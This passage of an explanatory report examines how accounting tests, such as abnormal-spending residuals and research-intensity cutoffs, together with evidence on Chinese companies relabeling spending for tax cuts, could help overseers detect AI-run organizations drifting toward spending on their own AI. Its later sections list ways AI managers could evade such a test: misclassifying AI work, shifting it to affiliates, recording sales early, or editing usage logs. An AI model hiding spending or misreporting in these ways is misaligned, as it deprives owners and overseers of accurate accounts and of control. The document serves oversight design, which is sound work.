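The equation uses last year's sales because managers may also inflate this year's sales with discounts, which would make normal expenses look low. Roychowdhury fitted the equation separately for each industry and year with at least 15 companies. The average values of a, b and c were about 0.152, 2.75 and 0.160, with amounts in millions of dollars. For a company with $1 billion of assets and $1 billion of sales, the equation with these values predicts expenses of about $315 million. If the company spends $275 million, its residual is −$40 million.

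The sample had 21,758 firm-years (one company in one year) from 1987 to 2001. Roychowdhury picked out 503 in which a company made a profit of less than 0.5% of its assets, because managers who cut spending to avoid a loss would often report a profit that small. The evidence suggested that these companies had cut discretionary expenses, and that some had also offered discounts or produced more than they needed. The behavior was less common where sophisticated investors held shares.

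This shows that a group of companies behaved differently, but it's much harder to say which ones did. Before any adjustment, discretionary expenses averaged 36.6% of assets in the suspect group and 44.2% in the rest. Roychowdhury's test statistic implies a standard deviation of about 26 points, so the groups overlap almost completely. If both followed a bell curve, a random suspect company would spend less relative to its assets than a random other company only about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The equation improves on this by accounting for sales and industry, but on average it explains only 38% of the variation in discretionary expenses.

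Gunny used a separate equation for research. In the form that Nagar and Radhakrishnan (2015), in *Firm Life Cycle and Real-Activity Based Earnings Management*, give, it is

R/A = a + b(1/A) + c log(M) + dQ + e(F/A) + f(R₋₁/A) + residual.

R is this year's research spending and R₋₁ is last year's. M is the market value of the company's shares. Q is the market value of its shares and debt divided by its assets, which tends to be high when investors see good opportunities. F is the money the company generates internally, before research and depreciation. If an AI-run firm spent far more on research than this equation predicted, the usual reasons (rich opportunities, ample funds or an already large research program) would not explain the excess.

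### What abnormal spending has meant in practice

Gunny (2010), in *The Relation Between Earnings Management Using Real Activities Manipulation and Future Performance*, found that abnormal cuts in research were more common among companies that only just made a profit or only just matched last year's. Companies that reached these targets with the help of cuts in research and other spending, or similar measures, later did better than companies that took no such measures, whether those companies missed the targets or just met them. Good managers may have cut weak projects, or may have used the results to signal that they expected better years. *The Theory and Practice of Myopic Management* (2010) instead found that cutting spending to inflate current profit lowers a company's value in the long run.

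Nagar and Radhakrishnan suggest that both can be right, depending on a company's stage of life. In 60,151 firm-years from 1987 to 2014, mature companies that used such measures to avoid a loss did better over the next three years, while growing companies did not. The result is fragile, because the evidence of manipulation disappeared at every stage when they compared companies with others of similar profitability. An overseer needs to know more than the size of a residual if the same residual can accompany good management at one company and bad management at another.

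The residual often reflects a deliberate choice of strategy. *A Simple Approach to Better Distinguish Real Earnings Manipulation from Strategy Changes* (Christensen, Huffman and colleagues, 2016) points out that a company can depart from its industry's norms for business reasons, without trying to mislead anyone. A software firm that decides to enter a new market will spend more on research than its current sales predict. The equation has no term for that decision, so the extra spending ends up in the residual.

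*An empirical assessment of real activities manipulation measures* finds that Roychowdhury's measures are suspiciously large, persist over time and vary predictably with company performance. The measures probably reflect some opportunism, but also ordinary differences between businesses.

Researchers can also misjudge how often their tests signal manipulation where there is none. *Measuring Real Activity Management* (Cohen, Pandit and colleagues, 2020) found that the actual rates for common measures often differed from the intended ones, especially for companies with extreme performance or other extreme characteristics. A test meant to have a 5% false alarm rate might therefore have a much higher one among AI-run organizations, which could grow at extreme rates and have very few employees.

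The accounting scholar Ray Ball raises a more basic objection. According to *Distinguishing accruals-based from real-based earnings management* (Gerakos, Rabe and Resutek, 2025), he finds it implausible that academics can detect manipulation with public data when auditors, who have better data and a reason to look, apparently can't. Gerakos and colleagues respond by checking whether companies later lose sales, as they should if managers cut useful spending to raise this year's profit. They find a pattern that fits such cuts in annual results but not in quarterly ones, perhaps because managers have little time to change operations in the last weeks of a quarter.

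### Four things to check

The same approach can work for an AI-run organization if the overseer treats the residual as a reason to investigate and uses other evidence to explain it.

**Size.** In Coad's data on large research spenders, a company's yearly ratio typically differed from its own average by 5.3 percentage points. If these differences followed a bell curve, a company would be more than 8.7 points above its average in about 5% of years. For research intensity, 8.7 points is a reasonable threshold to start from, but only a starting point, because very high ratios are more common than a bell curve predicts. The amount of money matters too, since one percentage point is $10 million at the drug firm described earlier and $750 million at Lockheed Martin.

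The limit can be much tighter for spending on the organization's own AI, if its accounts show that spending separately. The drug firm's board approved $30 million, so it could reasonably ask for an explanation once spending passed $35 million, long before it reached $90 million.

A single year of high spending often has a simple cause, so an overseer could wait to see whether it persists. If 5% of innocent organizations exceed the cutoff each year and the years are independent, only about 1 in 8,000 will exceed it three years running. But abnormal spending tends to last even at innocent organizations. If an organization over the cutoff has a 60% chance of exceeding it again the next year, 1.8% will exceed it three years running, or about 1 in 55. Waiting three years therefore removes fewer than two thirds of the false alarms, and AI managers could do a lot in that time. An overseer with monthly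 records of compute use could look for three high months instead.

**No matching gain.** In the model that Gerakos and colleagues use, each dollar spent beyond the best level returns less than a dollar of future sales. For the drug firm with a 60% margin, an extra $60 million a year on its AI pays for itself if it eventually raises sales by $100 million a year or cuts other costs by $60 million. New drugs take too long to reach the market for sales to be a useful early sign, so the overseer would have to check whether trials have become quicker or more compounds have passed them. A failed drug is weak evidence of overspending, since most new drugs fail anyway. For an agency that handles disability claims, the equivalent measures are how many claims it decides correctly and how long people wait.

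Spending without human approval would warrant scrutiny. The overseer should find out whether someone with authority who understood the spending agreed to it in advance, as with an approved budget. This takes days instead of years and needs no statistical model.

Waiting for all four signs would take too long. Large unapproved spending justifies an inquiry at once, even if there has not been time for a gain to appear. If people with authority approved the spending, the overseer can write down what gain they expect and by when, and check again on that date. Small unapproved amounts are also worth asking about if they recur, because they may be the start of drift.

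### How many flags would be right?

Even a fairly good test would mostly flag organizations that aren't drifting if drift were rare. If 10 of 1,000 AI-run organizations were drifting, a test that caught 60% of them and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest would flag 6 drifting organizations and about 50 others. Only about 11% of its flags would be right, and it would miss 4 drifting organizations.

In general, if p is the share of organizations that are drifting, d the share of those that the test catches, and f the share of innocent ones that it flags, the share of flags that are right is

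pd / [pd + (1 − p)f].

All the rates below are invented, because nobody knows the real ones.

| Organizations drifting, out of 1,000 | Share caught | Innocent organizations flagged | Right flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 5% | 6 | About 50 | 11% |
| 10 | 90% | 5% | 9 | About 50 | 15% |
| 10 | 60% | 1% | 6 | About 10 | 38% |
| 100 | 60% | 5% | 60 | 45 | 57% |
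| 10 | 30% | 5% | 3 | About 50 | 6% |

Reducing false alarms helps much more than catching more of the organizations that drift, because far more organizations don't drift. The share that do matters just as much, and there is less evidence about it than about the other numbers.

The last row is probably closest to how well a test based on research intensity could perform. With a standard deviation of 5.3 points and a cutoff of 8.7, drift would have to raise research intensity by about 10 points for the test to detect 60% of cases. If the drug firm raised spending on its own AI from 3% to 9% of revenue and left drug research alone, research intensity would rise by 6 points, and the test would detect about 30% of such firms. If it took the money from drug research instead, research intensity wouldn't change, and the test would flag 5% of such firms, the same rate as for firms that haven't drifted.

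Checking for approval would make the flags considerably more accurate. Suppose 90% of the innocent organizations among the 56 flagged can show that an informed person approved the spending. Suppose 2 of the 6 drifting ones can too, because their directors gave a convincing explanation of a plan they had misjudged. That leaves 4 drifting organizations and about 5 innocent ones, so nearly half of the remaining flags are correct. However, the two checks together catch only 4 of the original 10 drifting organizations.

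Whether an 11% hit rate is good enough depends on the response to a flag. If a first inquiry costs $20,000, investigating all 56 flagged organizations costs about $1.1 million, or $185,000 for each one found to be drifting. That would be cheap if drift at a large firm could waste tens of millions of dollars or do worse harm. But shutting down research at all 56 would stop about 50 programs that had not drifted, some of them with patients in the middle of a trial.

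False alarms also add up when the test runs every year. If the years were independent, about 40% of innocent organizations would receive at least one flag within a decade. Many could be flagged in the same year, for example after a jump in chip prices. An overseer can remove this shared effect by comparing each organization with its industry in the same year, as Roychowdhury does, but this also removes any drift across the whole industry.

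### Innocent explanations

Most flags will have an ordinary cause, and the organization's records should usually be enough to confirm it.

| Possible cause | What the figures would show | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Sales fell | The ratio rises while research spending stays flat | Sales and research spending, separately |
| Chips became more expensive | Spending rises while hours of chip use stay flat | Invoices and usage records |
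| Owners chose a new strategy | The ratio rises and stays high | Board minutes from before the spending began |
| The firm bought a research-heavy company | The ratio jumps on the date of the purchase | Accounts with and without the new company |
| Accounting rules changed | Reported research changes but cash spending doesn't | The auditor's notes and cash payments |

*R&D Accounting, Earnings Management, and Investment Efficiency* (2023) studied British companies when new rules required some of them to record certain development costs as an asset instead of an immediate expense. Before the change, the companies that had to switch cut actual research to reach profit targets. Afterward, they lowered the reported expense without cutting the spending. An overseer who tracked only the reported expense would have seen a similar cut both times.

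An innocent cause can coincide with drift, so the explanation should cover the size of the departure as well as its direction. If higher chip prices account for $15 million of a $60 million increase, the organization still has to explain the other $45 million.

### Unusually low spending

Low research spending can also be a warning, and most of the accounting research is about this problem. Nagar and Radhakrishnan quote a survey in which 80% of financial executives said they would cut research, advertising or maintenance to meet a profit target. AI managers with a strict target might do the same. If the drug firm is on course for a profit of $200 million and its target is $210 million, its AI managers can reach the target by canceling $10 million of early research, and the owners might not notice the loss of the resulting drug for ten years.

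Cutting research to meet a profit target is drift if the owners care about more than this year's profit, even though none of the money goes to AI. Roychowdhury's choice of suspects suggests looking for it by checking whether research spending falls in the years when the organization only just meets a target. A low ratio can also result from recording research under another heading or, as at Nvidia, from fast-growing sales.

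If the overseer keeps the 8.7-point cutoff for high ratios and adds the same cutoff for low ones, the number of innocent organizations flagged rises from about 50 to about 99. Keeping that number at 50 requires a cutoff of about 10.4 points on each side. On the low side, a cutoff in percentage points doesn't work for organizations that spend a small share of revenue on research, because a ratio of 8% can't fall by 10 points. A proportional limit, such as a fall of more than half, would work better for them.

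### What a flag should lead to

The first response should be to ask the organization to explain the departure and break down its spending, including compute. Someone who doesn't depend on the organization's AI systems should check the answer against invoices, usage records and approvals. Otherwise, the systems under suspicion would be explaining their own conduct, and nobody would be able to challenge the explanation.

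If the explanation is inadequate or doesn't arrive by a fixed date, the owners could hold spending on the organization's AI at the last approved level and require a human signature for new compute orders. This would limit further harm without interrupting drug trials or claims payments. An independent audit could then trace what the extra compute was used for. To remove the AI managers' authority over the budget, the owners would need much stronger evidence than a high ratio, such as proof that the managers had hidden spending or ignored an instruction.

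When an explanation holds up, the overseer should record it along with the gain the organization promised. The overseer can then spot an organization that promises faster trials every year and never delivers them, even if each explanation sounded reasonable at the time.

These records would slowly supply some of the cases that are missing today. Until then, overseers could add invented drift to the accounts of ordinary companies and count how often a test detects it. This would show how well the test detects the kinds of drift the simulation's designers thought of, but real drift might look different.

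Overseers would also need to inspect some organizations that the test did not flag, to learn how many drifting organizations it misses. In the example above, 4 of the roughly 944 unflagged organizations are drifting, so an overseer who picked among them at random would need about 236 inspections, on average, for each case found.

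## What happens when a research ratio becomes an official threshold?

When a government rewards companies for reaching a certain research intensity, many of them report a figure just above it. Some do more research to get there, and some relabel other spending as research. The best evidence comes from a Chinese tax cut for high-technology companies. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) estimated that relabeling made up 24.2% of the research reported by the large companies that responded to the tax cut. A test for drift in AI-run organizations would instead penalize a high ratio, so managers would have a reason to hide research.

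### Three official thresholds

China normally taxes corporate profits at 25%, but companies with high-technology status pay 15%. To get this status, a company's research over the past three years must reach a minimum share of its sales over the same period. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Measures for the Administration of High-tech Enterprise Accreditation* (2024), an English text of the national rules in force since 2016, the minimum depends on sales in the latest year:

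- 5% for companies with sales of up to 50 million yuan (about $7 million)
- 4% for sales above that and up to 200 million yuan (about $30 million)
- 3% for larger companies

The company must also do at least 60% of its research in China, have at least 10% of its staff in research and related technical work, and earn at least 60% of its revenue from high-technology products. The status lasts three years.

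A company just below the threshold can save a lot of tax by spending slightly more on research. Suppose a company with annual sales of 1 billion yuan and taxable profits of 100 million yuan spends 29 million yuan a year on research, or 2.9% of sales. If it meets the other conditions, spending another 1 million yuan a year would raise that share to 3% and cut its annual tax bill from 25 million yuan to 15 million.

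Britain gives extra cash to loss-making small and medium-sized companies that spend at least 30% of their total relevant expenditure on qualifying research. A guest article published by One Nucleus, a network of life science companies, compares two loss-making companies that each spend £100,000 on research. The one above the threshold receives £26,970, and the one below it receives £16,200. A company with £100,000 of research spending and £233,000 of other costs has a ratio of 30.03%. Another £1,000 of rent would lower the ratio to 29.94% and reduce the company's support by £10,770.

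The British rules make this cutoff less abrupt by allowing a "year of grace". According to RegFollower, a tax news service, a company that falls below the threshold can still claim the higher rate if it met the threshold in the previous accounting period, so a company whose ratio alternated between 32% and 28% could claim every year. The year of grace applies only to periods that started in April 2024 or later. For earlier periods, the threshold is 40%.

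Under the European Union's rules on state aid, which is government support for particular companies, a firm can qualify as an "innovative enterprise" by spending a minimum share of its operating costs on research. The drug firm in the earlier examples spends an amount on research equal to 20% of its revenue but 25% of its operating costs, so it would reach a given percentage more easily under the EU's definition than under China's, which uses revenue.

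EU governments normally need the European Commission's approval before they grant aid, but a regulation exempts some categories of aid. The current version expires at the end of 2026, according to Lexxion's *The Draft New GBER*, and the Commission plans for a revised one to take effect on January 1, 2027. The Guild, a group of universities, welcomes the draft's treatment of innovative enterprises as a distinct category in its position paper *Universities call for smarter State aid rules to strengthen Europe’s innovation capacity* (2026).

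### How Chinese companies responded

Chen and colleagues used the tax returns of Chinese manufacturers from 2008 to 2011, which cover about 300,000 companies a year. About 8% of the companies reported any research. They compared these returns with a separate survey of manufacturers for 2006 and 2007, before a tax reform in 2008. The reform replaced a single 5% cutoff for all companies with cutoffs of 6% for small companies, 4% for medium-sized ones and 3% for large ones.

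In 2011, many small companies reported ratios just above 6%, many medium-sized ones just above 4%, and many large ones just above 3%. No group clustered at another group's cutoff, and before the reform companies clustered only at 5%. If companies simply liked round numbers, every group would have clustered at the same ones. Large foreign-owned companies did not cluster before 2008, when they already paid low tax rates, but they began to cluster at 3% once the reform ended their special rates.

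To estimate what companies would have reported without the tax cut, the researchers fitted a smooth curve to the distribution of ratios, leaving out the range around each cutoff where companies might have responded. The difference between the curve and the actual distribution gives the increase in reported research within that range.

| Company size | Cutoff | Increase in reported research, 2011 | Drop in other administrative expenses at the cutoff |
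|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 6% | 10% | 1.4% of sales |
| Medium | 4% | 17% | 1.3% of sales |
| Large | 3% | 25% | 0.8% of sales |

In China in 2011, about 80% of the small companies close enough to the cutoff to benefit from reaching it stayed below it, as did half of the large ones. Some presumably could not meet the other conditions, and others may have found certification too expensive. The paperwork might be much cheaper for AI managers, in which case a cutoff would influence more organizations than it did in China.

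### Separating relabeling from real research

The last column of the table is the main evidence of relabeling. In Chinese accounts, research is part of administrative expenses, along with office salaries, business travel and equipment, but the tax data list it separately. If a company relabels 1 million yuan of travel as research, its other administrative expenses fall by that amount, whereas spending on new research need not reduce them.

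At large companies, these other expenses dropped at the cutoff by about a quarter of the research spending that the tax cut required. Chen and colleagues found no such drop when they tested each group at the other groups' cutoffs. They also found no sign that companies manipulated their sales or their non-administrative expenses.

The drop is not proof of relabeling, because companies decide whether to aim for the cutoff, and those that do may differ from those that don't. A company might also save on office costs to pay for real research, or notice research that it had previously failed to count. Chen and colleagues therefore built a model in which each company chooses how much real research to do and how much other spending to relabel. Real research makes the company more productive later, while relabeling only brings the tax cut and a risk of punishment. If δ is the relabeled share of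 reported research, the expected cost of relabeling, per yuan of reported research, is

(e^(ηδ) − 1)/η.

The parameter η determines how quickly the cost of relabeling rises as the relabeled share grows. The researchers simulated 30,000 companies and adjusted the model until it matched the real data for large companies, including the spread of research ratios, the productivity of companies on each side of the cutoff, and the drop in other administrative expenses. The best fit was an η of about 6.8, which means that raising the relabeled share from 10% to 20% roughly triples the cost, and raising it from 20% to 40% multiplies the cost by almost five.

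In the model, the relabeled share of a company's reported research averaged 24.2%, ranging from 4.3% at the 10th percentile to 42.3% at the 90th. Companies with few promising projects relabeled the most. When the researchers assumed that a quarter of the drop in administrative expenses was real, the estimated cost of relabeling rose slightly and the other parameters barely changed.

The 24.2% is a share of all the research these companies reported, not of the increase caused by the tax cut. In a working paper, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2018, revised 2019) attribute about 37% of the increase to relabeling, using a method that does not depend on the model. The published model suggests a higher figure. Its median responding company raised real research by 16.4%, for example from 100 to 116.4. If relabeling was 24.2% of the total, the company would have reported about 154, so relabeling would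 account for 37 of the 54 added, or more than two thirds. This calculation is rough because it combines a median with an average, but it leaves the split of the increase much less certain than the 24.2% might suggest.

Larger rewards lead to more relabeling. In simulations with a 6% cutoff, reducing the special tax rate from 21% to 10% raised the relabeled share by almost 10 percentage points. Larger penalties should have the same effect, which is another reason to begin by asking for an explanation.

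Chinese authorities have recently become much stricter. At least 6,649 companies have lost their high-technology status since the start of 2025, according to *China's Dayou Energy Drops After Units Lose High-Tech Status* (Chen Yikan, 2026), a Yicai news report. Two of them are coal mines that together owe about 336 million yuan ($50 million) in back taxes and late fees. Their owner said only that some of their activities did not meet the requirements, so the research ratio may not have been the problem. A tax researcher quoted in the report says some companies used fraudulent financial data and inflated their revenue from high-technology products. Companies may therefore manipulate whichever condition is easiest to meet on paper.

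Caixin Global (2026) counts 69 listed companies that had disclosed a total of more than 4.9 billion yuan in back taxes, late fees and fines by early June 2026. Fewer than ten had done so in the same period each year in 2024 and 2025. High-technology status was one of several tax benefits under review, so the total does not measure false research claims.

### A cutoff that penalizes high ratios

Under a test for drift, managers would want to keep reported research spending below the cutoff. Suppose an overseer investigates any drug firm that spends more than 5% of revenue on its own AI. A firm with $1 billion in revenue that spends $90 million on its AI could report $49 million as AI work and $41 million as computer support. Its total costs would be correct, and every payment would have a real invoice.

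Companies can probably hide research spending more easily than they can make it up. A Chinese company that wants the tax cut has to apply, describe its projects and pay for a special audit, so the auditor starts with a list of claims to check. If a company understates its research spending by leaving some of it out, the auditor has to find the missing part among the company's other spending.

An overseer could look for the reverse of the Chinese pattern, with many organizations just below the cutoff and unusually high spending under other headings. But the Chinese pattern is visible because roughly 24,000 manufacturers a year report research. With 1,000 AI-run organizations and 30 of them near the cutoff, a cluster could easily be chance. There might not be a cluster at all, because an AI-run organization might report far less than the cutoff to avoid attention. A Chinese company has no similar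 reason to report far more than its cutoff, since doing so brings no further tax cut.

A test for drift would also give auditors less of an advantage than the Chinese program does. Chen and colleagues compare the program with an ordinary tax credit, which pays every company for each extra bit of research. The credit would cost the government far less for each gain in real research if nobody relabeled, but more than the existing program if companies relabeled 24% of what they reported. Tax officials can check the Chinese program's applicants closely because there are relatively few of them, whereas a credit would spread the same effort across every company that does research. A test for drift would have the same problem, because the organizations worth checking would include those that report very little.

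Managers could also respond by actually cutting research, and which research they cut would depend on the ratio the overseer used. Suppose the overseer limited all research to 20% of revenue. A drug firm already at the limit could spend more on its own AI only by cutting drug research, which is the shift the owners are worried about. A limit on the self-improvement share alone would not have this effect.

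Tax relief gives companies some reason not to hide research. A British company that qualified for the higher rate would lose up to £269,700 by leaving £1 million of research out of its claim. Its managers might still report a high figure to the tax office and a low one to the overseer, so the overseer should ask for both figures and have the company explain any difference. The figures need not match, because the definitions differ. Tax relief gives the company no reason to disclose how much of the research was on its own AI.

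### Accounting choices that change the ratio

Suppose the drug firm has revenue of $1 billion and spends $200 million on research, including $60 million on its own AI. The table shows how four accounting choices would change its reported ratio. Some of these choices can be legitimate, depending on the facts.

| Choice | Reported research | Reported revenue | Ratio | Evidence that would expose a false figure |
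|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $200 million | $1,000 million | 20% | – |
| Classify the AI work as computer support | $140 million | $1,000 million | 14% | Project records and logs of compute use |
| Treat the AI work as an asset and spread its cost over five years | $152 million | $1,000 million | 15.2% | Cash payments and the list of assets |
| Buy the AI work from an affiliate as a service | $140 million | $1,000 million | 14% | The affiliate's accounts and the contract |
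| Record $100 million of next year's sales early | $200 million | $1,100 million | 18.2% | Delivery records and customers' accounts |

Classification is the hardest to police. China's tax authority keeps records of invoices between companies and their business partners, so expenses are hard to invent. But an invoice for a computer doesn't show whether a researcher or an accountant used it, and Chen and colleagues note that an audit may not reveal this either. Compute bills don't show who used the compute either, and usage logs solve this problem only if the AI managers can't edit them.

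Chinese applicants have to provide several records that officials can compare. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Notice on high-tech enterprise accreditation and management in 2026* (2026) requires three years of tax returns and certified financial reports, as well as a description of the company's research and its separate research accounts. Yunnan's tax bureau checks an applicant's three-year ratio against its tax returns, according to the provincial Department of Science and Technology's plan for simplifying applications, *云南省科技型企业创新政策扶持（以高新技术企业为例）“一件事”工作方案*. These comparisons catch companies that give different figures to different officials, but not those that mislabel the same expense in every record.

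Capitalizing development work, or treating it as an asset, delays the expense. In the first year, only $12 million of the $60 million counts. If the firm spends $60 million every year, the annual charge reaches $60 million in the fifth year and the understatement disappears. If its spending doubles every year, the charge stays below 40% of that year's spending. Auditors can check whether the work meets the accounting rules for an asset.

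British rules address purchases from affiliates by counting the whole group. *CIRD123000*, guidance from the British tax authority HMRC, includes the spending of all companies connected to the claimant, in Britain or elsewhere. This stops a group from putting its research into one small company with a very high ratio. In a test for drift, the same rule would catch AI work that the drug firm had moved to an affiliate, but it would also let the firm dilute its ratio. Buying a wholesaler with $1 billion in revenue and no research would lower the group's ratio from 20% to 10%. The overseer should therefore examine each company as well as the group.

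Recording sales early lowers the ratio only temporarily. If the drug firm moves $100 million of next year's sales into this year, next year's revenue falls to $900 million and the ratio rises to 22.2%, unless the firm moves even more sales forward from the year after. China's use of three-year totals reduces the benefit further, because moving sales between two years in the same period doesn't change the total. Chen and colleagues suggest two reasons why they found no manipulation of sales: customers' invoices provide an outside record, and managers want to report high sales because others judge their performance by them. In a test for drift, the second reason would encourage manipulation, because inflating sales would also lower the research ratio.
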